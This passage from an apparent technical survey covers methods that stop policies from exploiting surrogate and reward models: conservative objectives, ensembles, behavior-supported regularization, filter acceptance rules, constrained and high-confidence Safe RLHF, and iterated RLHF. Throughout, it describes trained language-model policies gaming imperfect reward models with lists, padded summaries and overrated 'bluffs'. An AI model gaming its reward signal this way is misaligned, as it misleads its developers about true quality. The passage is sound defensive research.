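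When all designs are equally good, overrating the winner may disappoint the engineer but doesn't lead to a worse choice. It does lead to one when the surrogate is least accurate on the worst designs. Suppose 90 of the designs have a true value of 0, and the surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 are unlike anything in the dataset, with a true value of −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. A random choice has an average true value of −0.2. Choosing the design with the highest score does much worse on average, unless the engineer first lowers each score to allow for its likely error.

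| Deducted from each score | Chance of choosing a poor design | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | −1.0 |
| One standard deviation of its error | 15% | −0.3 |
| Two standard deviations | 3% | −0.05 |

To make these deductions, the engineer has to know how large the error in each score is likely to be.

### Conservative Objective Models

Trabucco and colleagues' method avoids estimating errors. It runs the optimizer while the surrogate is still in training, and lowers the scores of whatever designs the optimizer finds. Each training step goes as follows:

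1. Take a design from the dataset.
2. Improve its score by 50 steps of gradient ascent, which changes the design slightly each time in the direction that raises the surrogate's score fastest.
3. Adjust the surrogate's parameters to reduce a loss that compares the designs found this way with those in the dataset.

With *f̂*(*x*) for the surrogate's score and *y* for the measured value, the loss is

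$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\Big)$$

The squared error keeps the surrogate close to the measurements. The term multiplied by α lowers the scores of the found designs and raises the scores of designs in the dataset, because only lowering scores would also make the surrogate score designs it has data on too low. After training, the engineer starts from the best design in the dataset and takes the same 50 steps. Stopping there keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the scores.

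A short calculation shows what the trade-off weight α does. Suppose that the surrogate can take any value at each design, that there are plenty of data with distribution *D*, and that the found designs have a fixed distribution μ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero at each design gives

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right)$$

A design's score falls by 4α if the optimizer finds it five times as often as it occurs in the data, and rises by α/2 if the optimizer finds it half as often. Averaged over the designs the optimizer finds, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence of μ from *D*, which is never negative. In real training, μ shifts as the surrogate changes, and lowering one design's score also lowers the scores of similar designs.

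If α is too small, the model still overestimates some designs. If it is too large, every new design scores below the dataset's designs and the optimizer stays where it started. The right value depends on the scale of the objective, so Trabucco and colleagues don't fix α directly. They limit how much higher the found designs may score, on average, than the dataset's designs, and the algorithm adjusts α to meet that limit. After normalizing the objectives, they used a limit of 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones.

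They also prove that, for a large enough α, the average score of the found designs is no higher than their average true value. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There is a limit on how fast the true objective can change from one design to the next, and the surrogate can change sufficiently faster than that.
- The surrogate network follows the neural tangent kernel model, which treats training as if the network were linear in its parameters.
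- Random noise in the gradient ascent gives every design some chance of being found.

The result holds only on average, so the surrogate may still overrate individual designs. The theorem also doesn't specify how large α must be. A lower bound is not enough to make a surrogate useful, since one that gave every new design an extremely low score would also satisfy the bound.

The 2021 benchmark had seven design tasks, including superconducting materials, robot bodies, DNA sequences and the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best. Conservative Objective Models had an average normalized score of 0.985. Gradient ascent averaged 0.750 when it optimized a single ordinary surrogate, 0.852 with the mean of several and 0.829 with their minimum. The conservative method and a rival that used a generative model were each at or near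 the top on four tasks. The conservative method had its largest advantage on the hopping controller, but plain gradient ascent scored slightly higher on eight-letter DNA sequences.

### Source critics

In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) leave the surrogate unchanged and add a second network, the source critic. They train it to give high values to designs from the dataset and low values to newly proposed ones, while limiting how quickly its output can change between similar designs. The search is then restricted to designs that score at least as high with the critic as the average design in the dataset.

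The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty. It maximizes the surrogate's score minus λ times the design's shortfall according to the critic. It adjusts λ during the search, using an approximate form of Lagrangian duality to choose among 200 settings that range from ignoring the critic to ignoring the surrogate. When Yao and colleagues fixed the setting by hand, no single value worked best on all tasks.

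In one task, the critic steered the search away from a kind of molecule that the surrogate predicted poorly. The aim was to find a molecule with a high score for repelling water. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the dataset had two or more carbon rings, and the surrogate's typical error on those was 25.5, compared with 4.6 on the whole dataset. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose where to search next, proposed a molecule with two rings that scored poorly. With the critic, it proposed a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, about twice the best value in the dataset.

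Yao and colleagues compared up to 16 methods, including Conservative Objective Models, on each of eight tasks. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | One design tested | Best of 128 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization with source critic | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Conservative Objective Models | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Gradient ascent with source critic | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Bayesian optimization | 8.8 | 6.6 |
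| Gradient ascent | 9.0 | 11.0 |

Conservative Objective Models came second overall when each method could test only one design, but fell to the middle of the ranking when each could test 128. This makes sense, because one overrated design matters less if 127 others can make up for it. A developer who trains one policy and deploys it is closer to the one-design case.

### Ensembles of reward models

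For language models, the usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how far they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two conservative scores computed from *k* reward models with scores *r̂*₁ to *r̂*ₖ:

$$\hat r_{\min}(y) = \min_i \hat r_i(y), \qquad \hat r_{\text{pen}}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \hat r_i(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\hat r_i(y)\big)$$

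Suppose five reward models all give one response a score of 2, and give another response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The second response has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2. The first has the higher minimum, 2 to 1, and also scores higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, by 2 to −1.5. Unlike the minimum, the variance penalty has a coefficient to tune, and a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

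The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-*n* with *n* up to 12,500, neither conservative score led to overoptimization, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. The plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with correct labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

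Under reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. Without the conservative scores, the coefficient had to be 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and this constant can distort the minimum across models. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other models have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the constants by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

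### When the reward models share a mistake

Ensembles help only if their members disagree where they are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

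This kind of disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In best-of-*n* tests on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble drawn from five runs. The method of combining scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it. Taking the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall, though it slightly beat the mean on summaries with smaller reward models. The minimum may have looked better in the earlier study because that study's reward models were small and many of their training labels were wrong, which gives each model more errors that the others don't share.

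Some errors survived in every ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful learned to answer with lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

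Afrin and Shihab make the limit precise. Let each reward model's error be a shared part *c* plus an independent part *u* of its own. For *J* reward models, the variance of the error in their mean score, and their expected disagreement, are

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging reward models reduces only the independent part of their errors, and disagreement between them measures only that part. If the shared and independent parts each have a variance of 0.5, the mean of five models has an error variance of 0.6, and the mean of 100 has one of 0.505. Adding more models can't bring the variance below 0.5, which the mean of two models would reach if their errors were fully independent. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good responses, a single model overrates it by 3.2 on average, the mean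 of five models by 2.5, and the mean of 100 by 2.3.

They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every reward model in the ensemble. Suppose every model scores lists 2 points higher than other answers. The models may all overrate lists, or lists may really be 2 points better, and the scores would be the same either way. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human labels, to tell these cases apart.

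If researchers measure shared error by treating one stronger judge as the truth, that judge's own random errors appear in the measured error of every reward model and look like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab solve this by measuring the errors against two judges whose mistakes are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate language model, and using only the covariance between the two sets of measurements.

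Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that choosing new comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Methods that need less computation may have the same problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single network with several final layers and takes the minimum of their scores, which saves memory but probably makes the ensemble members share even more errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) studies an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to one existing reward model.

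### Penalizing unfamiliar tokens

A developer can also measure how far a response is from the reward model's training data without relying on disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) describes Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which trains the reward model to also predict the next token of the responses in its training data. BSPO treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 1 in 10,000.

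Standard PPO trains a value network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. BSPO changes the network's training target only when the latest token is unsupported, setting it to −15, which is lower than any real reward. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, and once it stops using them, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training. An ensemble penalty, by contrast, also changes the scores of familiar responses.

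Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version, each round improves the policy's proxy reward until it is the highest that any policy using only supported tokens can achieve. This guarantee is useful only if the proxy is accurate on supported responses. To check the proxy's accuracy, they compared responses generated during training with the initial model's, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model to decide which was better. In three runs, the proxy picked the better response 72% to 76% of the time when the new response contained only supported tokens, and 58% to 62% of the time otherwise.

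They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. Gold reward kept rising with BSPO but fell at some point with most of the alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles. In another test, they trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset, without gold labels, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against the initial policy.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
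|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The token rule misses some errors. Lists made up 8% of the responses in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, so their tokens would count as supported, and BSPO wouldn't stop a policy from using lists in half of its responses. A response can also be strange as a whole even when each of its tokens is plausible. Dai and colleagues add that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported response.

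### Changing the score or limiting the movement

A conservative estimate lowers the reward of responses whose scores are unreliable, whereas a KL penalty depends only on how much more probable a response has become. With both, the best policy is the usual exponential tilt, but with the lowered reward in place of the proxy reward. Suppose two rare responses both have a proxy reward of 5, but one score is reliable and the other is doubtful enough that the conservative estimate subtracts 4. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reliable response's probability by 148 before renormalizing, and the doubtful one's by only 2.7. With the KL penalty alone, it would multiply both by 148.

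On the other hand, a KL penalty needs no information about where the reward model is wrong. If a deduction misses an error, nothing else in the conservative estimate limits how far the policy moves toward it. That may be why the ensembles in the reinforcement learning experiments still needed a small KL penalty.

Dai and colleagues' results also suggest that distance from the reference policy is a poor predictor of where the reward model fails. Gold reward kept rising in BSPO runs at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall in runs with KL penalties.

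### The cost of pessimism

Conservative estimates can penalize good answers for being new. Suppose five reward models give an unusual but excellent answer scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and −1, and all give a routine answer 2. The unusual answer has the higher mean, 2.8 against 2, but its minimum is −1, so choosing conservatively by the minimum score would reject it in favor of the routine answer.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the goal of maximizing worst-case value. They propose minimizing worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy would earn under the same true rewards. They assume that the true and proxy rewards for a prompt's responses differ by a total of at most δ.

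Take three responses with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let δ be 2.

| Goal | Probabilities | Reward if the proxy is right | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Least worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The policy with the best worst-case value splits its probability evenly, because any response it favored could be overrated. But it has the highest worst-case regret, because the top response could also be worth 4, and the policy would give it only half the time. Minimizing worst-case regret balances the risk of relying on an overrated response against the risk of giving a good response too rarely. As δ grows, the regret-minimizing policy gives some probability to more responses, adding the highest-scoring ones first.

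Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy if the proxy ranks all responses correctly. But if the ranking is correct, always giving the top-scoring response earns the most true reward, so neither precaution is needed. If the top-scoring response is a bluff, the regret policy still gives it at least as much probability as any other response.

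Their practical algorithm works on samples of responses and adds a bonus to the proxy reward. The bonus is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. An ensemble penalty would often lower the scores of these same responses. The bonus helps both good new answers and new ways of exploiting the reward model to spread.

Wang and colleagues also compared these methods directly, using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, five random seeds, and a separate "gold" reward model in place of true reward. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, measured as improvement over the initial policy, and the proxy reward at that point.

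| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble with uncertainty penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Mean of ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

BSPO and the ensembles peaked below ordinary PPO, which contradicts the earlier studies. The proxy in this test agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, so conservative methods may have had less error to prevent. Comparing peak reward also favours methods without protection, because it ignores how far reward falls afterwards. That fall matters to a developer who can't measure true reward and so can't tell when to stop. The regret method needs such measurements too, since Wang and colleagues used scores from a stronger reward model to set its initial δ and tune its other settings.

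## Filter rules for accepting or rejecting a policy

A filter is a rule for deciding, after each step, whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one. KL penalties and conservative estimates, by contrast, change what the policy is trained to maximize. Filters come from constrained optimization, where a design must perform well and stay within limits. A wing, for example, must be light without bending too far. Language models have constraints too, such as a limit on how often they give harmful responses.

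### The exchange rate in a penalty

The older way to handle a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the objective. If *f*(*x*) is the objective and the violation *h*(*x*) measures how far a design breaks the constraints, the engineer maximizes

$$f(x) - w\,h(x)$$

The weight *w* sets how much performance makes up for one unit of violation. Suppose the engineer wants to maximize 6*x* − *x*², as in the earlier example, but *x* must not exceed 2, so the violation is the amount by which *x* exceeds 2. With a weight of 1, the penalized objective peaks at *x* = 2.5, which breaks the constraint. Any weight of 2 or more gives the right answer, *x* = 2. That minimum weight is the slope of the objective at the solution, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. *A Brief History of Filter Methods* (Fletcher, Leyffer and Toint, 2006) points out that a suitable weight generally depends on the solution,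 which makes it hard to find.

A very large penalty weight *w* slows the search when the constraint is curved. Suppose designs must lie on a circle of radius 1, and the objective rises by 1 per unit of distance along it. A straight step of length *s* leaves the circle by about *s*²/2, so the penalized objective improves only if *s* is less than 2/*w*. With a weight of 1,000, every step must be shorter than 0.002.

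Some methods adjust the weight during the search. According to Dakota's manual, these adjustments have slowed convergence, and the intermediate designs often violated the constraints.

### How a filter decides

Fletcher and Leyffer, in *Nonlinear programming without a penalty function*, introduced the filter to avoid choosing a penalty weight. One point dominates another if its violation is no higher and its objective is no lower. The filter is a list of violation and objective pairs, none of which dominates another. In its simplest form, the method accepts a new point only if no stored pair dominates it. The example below applies this rule to four invented points.

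| Point | Violation | Objective | Decision | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | Accept, because the list is empty | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 55 | Accept, because its objective is higher | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 49 | Reject, because point 1 dominates it | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 52 | Accept, and remove point 1, which it dominates | 2, 4 |

With a penalty, the weight would determine whether the move from point 1 to point 2 looks like an improvement or a mistake. The score rises from 42 to 43 with a weight of 2 but falls from 38 to 37 with a weight of 3.

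The stored list also prevents cycling. *Global Convergence of a Line-Search Filter Differential Dynamic Programming Method* (2026) uses it for this purpose in control problems. Without the list, a method that accepted any improvement in either quantity could alternate between points 1 and 2 forever, improving the objective on one step and reducing the violation on the next.

*Unifying nonlinearly constrained nonconvex optimization* (Vanaret and Leyffer, 2024) lists 15 leading solvers. Three, including the widely used IPOPT, offer a filter, and most of the others combine the objective and the constraint violation into one score.

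### What convergence requires

The simple rule would allow endless tiny improvements, such as violations of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, which never fall below 2. Filter methods therefore add a margin. For every stored pair (*h*ⱼ, *f*ⱼ), a new point must satisfy

$$h(x) \le \beta\,h_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) \ge f_j + \gamma\,h(x)$$

where β is a little below 1 and γ a little above 0. Dakota's manual calls this a slanting filter, because the required gain in the objective grows with the violation. If the method keeps adding pairs, the margin forces their violations toward zero. Each new pair rules out a patch of the plane that the earlier pairs allowed, and for violations above any fixed positive level the patch has at least a certain area. As long as the objective and violation have limited ranges, there is room for only finitely many such patches.

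Filter methods also need an upper limit on violation. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, a point with an objective of 60 and a violation of 100 would pass the filter in the table. To prevent this, the filter starts with an artificial pair that has the maximum permitted violation and an objective that no point can beat.

*A Unified Funnel Restoration SQP Algorithm* (Kiessling, Leyffer and Vanaret, 2024) analyses the funnel, a method simpler than a filter that stores only an upper limit on constraint violation and tightens it over time. After a step that mainly reduces violation, the new limit is a weighted average of the old limit and the new violation. With equal weights, a limit of 10 and a new violation of 4 give a limit of 7.

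These rules lead to points that satisfy the constraints but may have poor objective values. For example, the filter would accept successive points with violations of 8, 4, 2 and 1 even if the objective got worse each time. Filter methods therefore add a switching condition. When the surrogate predicts a large enough gain in the objective, the actual gain must be at least a fixed fraction of the predicted gain, as in a ratio test. In Vanaret and Leyffer's version, "large enough" means at least a constant times the square of the current violation, so the ratio test applies to more steps as the violation shrinks.

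If no design within the trust region satisfies even the approximate constraints, the method enters a restoration phase. It ignores the objective and reduces the constraint violation until it finds an acceptable point from which the main search can continue.

With these additions, Fletcher and colleagues report that one of three things happens:

- The restoration phase fails, for example because it reaches a local minimum of the violation that still breaks the constraints.
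- The method stops at a stationary point of the constrained problem.
- The designs come arbitrarily close to a point that satisfies the constraints and is either stationary or degenerate (technically, it fails the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification).

The proofs assume that the designs stay in a bounded region, that the objective and constraints are twice continuously differentiable, and that the surrogates' curvature is limited. An earlier proof also required the best possible solution to each approximate problem, which can be very hard to compute. *Global convergence of a trust-region SQP-filter algorithm for general nonlinear programming* (Fletcher, Gould and colleagues, 2003) removed that requirement.

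*Multi-Objective Trust-Region Filter Method for Nonlinear Constraints using Inexact Gradients* (Berkemeier and Peitz, 2022) proves a similar result for surrogates without exact gradients. The proof requires fully linear surrogates for the objectives and the constraints, and a frozen reward model is not fully linear. Polling doesn't always solve the problem either, since Larson and colleagues cite examples in which a method that combines polling with a filter fails to converge to a stationary point.

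Dakota's default filter decides only whether to accept a design. According to Dakota's *filter* reference page, the ratio test still sets the trust radius, so a design can pass the filter while the radius shrinks. Dakota computes the ratio from a score that combines the objective with penalties for constraint violation. The weight of those penalties relative to the objective therefore still affects how far the next step can go.

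### Choosing an objective and a violation for a policy

Nobody appears to have published a test of filter acceptance in preference training, so using it on policies rests on analogy. How well it might work depends on what the developer measures.

The version closest to engineering practice uses the measured win rate against a fixed opponent as the objective, and the amount by which the harmful-response rate exceeds a set limit as the violation. If the limit is 1%, a policy that gives harmful responses 1.4% of the time has a violation of 0.4 percentage points. The filter could accept a policy that wins more often but is slightly more harmful, and later accept one that wins less often but is safer. Once policies meet the limit, their violation is zero and only the win rate matters. A developer who used the raw harmful-response rate as the violation would be aiming for a rate of zero, which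 a policy can reach by refusing every request.

An audited failure rate can include errors that ordinary comparisons miss, such as confident wrong answers that an expert has to check. It is most useful if the auditors don't miss the same errors as the labelers. Rare failures take many audits to rule out. With 95% confidence, 3,000 audits with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

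KL divergence is far easier to measure, but it doesn't measure harm. If the filter uses KL itself as the violation, only the reference policy has zero violation, so a convergent filter method would eventually return to it. A developer could instead use the excess over a KL budget, but every policy within the budget would then have zero violation, and the filter would add nothing to an ordinary test of the objective.

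Proxy reward is a poor choice of objective for the filter, because no earlier policy can dominate one with the highest proxy reward so far. Without a cap on violation, the filter therefore accepts every step that raises the proxy to a new high by at least the margin. In the example with bluffs, suppose the violation is the share of responses that are bluffs, and we run the filter on one tilted policy after another.

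| Tilt strength | Bluffs | Proxy reward | True reward | Filter with proxy reward | Filter with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | Start | Start |
| 1 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.46 | Accept | Accept |
| 1.57 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 16% | 0.95 | 0.47 | Accept | Reject |
| 3 | 38% | 1.32 | 0.17 | Accept | Reject |

The filter with proxy reward would make the same decisions if KL were the measure of violation. A cap of 12% on bluffs would stop it at a tilt strength of 1.57, but the developer would have to know where to set the cap. Capping KL instead would reduce the method to a KL budget.

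The convergence theorems describe what happens after unlimited steps, but a training run might include only ten acceptance tests, so the last accepted policy may still break the limit. The developer should therefore release the policy with the best win rate among those that meet the limit. Like a ratio test, a filter can reject a bad policy but can't direct training toward a better one.

### Constrained RLHF

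The nearest relatives that researchers have tested on language models adjust the exchange rate during training. A method called Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold τ. For a given multiplier λ, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c] - \tau\big) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

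where *ĉ* is the cost model's score. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, a standard procedure that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. The developer chooses a limit on cost instead of an exchange rate.

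*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this procedure guarantees safety only on average over the policies produced during training, and that developers can't average the parameters of a large model to get that result. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so developers again have to choose a weight.

An average can also hide rare harm. If 99 responses each have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 9.9, the average is zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

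*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. The aim was to raise safety while keeping the average helpfulness score at or above −0.647. Each prompt had two candidate responses.

| | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Shortfall in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, training prompts | −1.90 | −0.89 | 0.24 |
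| Trained policy, training prompts | −1.60 | −0.65 | 0.0006 |
| Trained policy, test prompts | −1.60 | −0.63 | 0 |

The method met its constraint on new prompts and improved both scores. But both scores came from learned models, so the results don't show that people would find the responses safer or more helpful.

Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to overoptimization in 2023, and Dai and colleagues re-implemented their approach as a baseline for their own. Dai and colleagues first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted gold reward against proxy reward to find the proxy score at which gold reward peaked. They then trained a policy to reach that score while staying close to the reference policy. The multiplier on proxy reward can become negative, which pushes the score back down if it overshoots the target. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multiplier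 between −1 and 1, but Dai and colleagues found that the multiplier then adjusted too slowly, so they clipped it to that range instead. With either version, the developer needs measurements of true reward to find the target.

None of these methods uses a filter's acceptance test. They usually measure violation with a cost model that is also learned, so a policy can exploit it just as it can exploit a reward model.

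### Accepting a policy only with high confidence

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed replacing a policy only when the data give high confidence that the new one is better. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a related idea to Safe RLHF. Their method has three stages:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
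2. Train a policy on the first set, using a stricter cost limit than the real one so that the policy is more likely to pass the final test.
3. Generate responses to the safety set, and return the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For *m* responses with average cost *c̄* and standard deviation *s*, the upper bound is

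$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 400 responses the bound is 0.02, so the method returns no policy. With 1,000 responses and the same average, the bound is −0.02 and the policy passes.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method's chance of returning an unsafe policy is no higher than a level the user chooses, such as 5%. They tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

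"Unsafe" here means that the true average of the cost model's scores is above the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the cost model. The limit is also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, which determine scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training loss that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down, which gives zero a clearer meaning. A developer could avoid both problems by applying the same test to human audits, but this would take much more work.

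### Noisy measurements

A filter compares policies on two noisy measurements, so a bad policy has two chances to look good. If a new policy is as good as the only stored one and the errors are independent, it looks worse on both measures a quarter of the time, so the filter accepts it 75% of the time. Even if the new policy is truly worse on both measures by one standard error of the difference, the filter accepts it 29% of the time.

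Noise can also block good policies, because a lucky measurement stays in the list until another pair dominates it. Suppose a developer has tested 20 policies with the same failure rate and the same true win rate, measuring each win rate with a standard error of 1 point. The filter keeps the highest result. A new policy with the same failure rate and a true win rate 1 point higher has a 22% chance of acceptance, compared with 76% if the developer had tested only one earlier policy.

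Measuring a stored policy again with fresh labels whenever it blocks a new one would remove much of this error. Another option is to store the uncertainty with each pair. Larson and colleagues describe a filter method that models the objective and constraints statistically and can accept a design based on the probability that it is acceptable. A funnel avoids part of the problem because it keeps no list of past win rates, but a measured failure rate that is low by chance would still tighten its limit too far.

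### Reusing an evaluation set

When a developer repeatedly tests policies on the same prompts, they keep the changes that do well on them, including some that help only on those prompts. The win rate on the evaluation set then becomes another proxy reward.

The guarantee can weaken quickly when a developer reuses the evaluation set. For one policy chosen without using that set, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives a margin of 2.8 points at 95% confidence with 2,400 independently chosen prompts. If the developer instead runs ten tests, learns only whether each policy passed, and uses each result to decide what to try next, the results could lead to any of 1,023 different policies. A margin that covers all of them is 4.7 points, and with 50 tests it is 8.9 points. If the developer sees the exact win rates, the results could lead to many more policies, so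 the guaranteed margin is wider still.

Chittepu and colleagues face a similar problem during training, when repeated checks on the training prompts make a policy look more likely to pass than it is. They widen the confidence interval to compensate. Their final guarantee covers a single safety test, so it doesn't hold if a developer retrains and retests after each failure. If ten unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, even with a fresh safety set each time. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%.

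Using new prompts for every test avoids the problem but takes more labels. The developer can use fewer labels by reusing one set during training and keeping another sealed until they have chosen a policy to release. If the sealed set also has 2,400 prompts and the developer uses it only once, the guaranteed margin for that policy is again 2.8 points.

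## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

To do more than reject bad steps, the developer has to improve the reward model, and that requires new information about the responses the policy now gives. Trust-region methods similarly rebuild the surrogate at the new design in every round.

### Why the surrogate has to be rebuilt

The earlier example with the objective 6*x* − *x*² shows what happens without this step. The surrogate at *x* = 0 is a straight line with slope 6, and it leads to *x* = 4. If the engineer keeps that line instead of fitting a new one, it still predicts that moving right will increase the objective. The true objective now falls in that direction, so the ratio test rejects every step, however short. The method stays at *x* = 4, where the objective is 8, instead of moving back toward the peak of 9.

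For a policy, recall that a small change described by a function *g*(*y*) changes true reward at the rate Cov(*r*, *g*). It changes proxy reward at the rate Cov(*r̂*, *g*). The gap between these rates satisfies

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r - r,\ g)| \ \le\ \mathrm{SD}(\hat r - r)\cdot \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

where SD is the standard deviation under the current policy. A reward model therefore has nearly the right slope if its error is nearly the same for all the responses the current policy gives. Errors on other responses don't affect the slope.

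The current policy keeps changing, and the reward model's error can change with it even if the reward model stays the same. In the example with bluffs, the reward model overrates bluffs by 3 points and makes no other mistakes. The standard deviation of its error is 0.30 under the reference policy and 0.90 under the policy where true reward peaks.

One round of new labels doesn't fully meet the theorems' conditions either, because the error in slope must shrink in proportion to the trust radius. If the reward model's typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, halving the radius requires four times as many labels.

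### Iterated RLHF

The nearest common practice is iterated RLHF, which repeats three steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy and ask labelers which is better.
2. Train a new reward model on these comparisons, often together with older ones.
3. Train the policy against the new reward model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces one motive for collecting new labels to a 2022 project whose reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had little data.

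The loop updates the reward model with new labels but doesn't test whether to accept each new policy. Both responses in a pair come from the same policy, so the labels don't show whether that policy is better than the previous one, and the developer can't compute the ratio of actual to predicted gain. The loop also has no rule for returning to the previous policy after a bad round or for shortening the next round.

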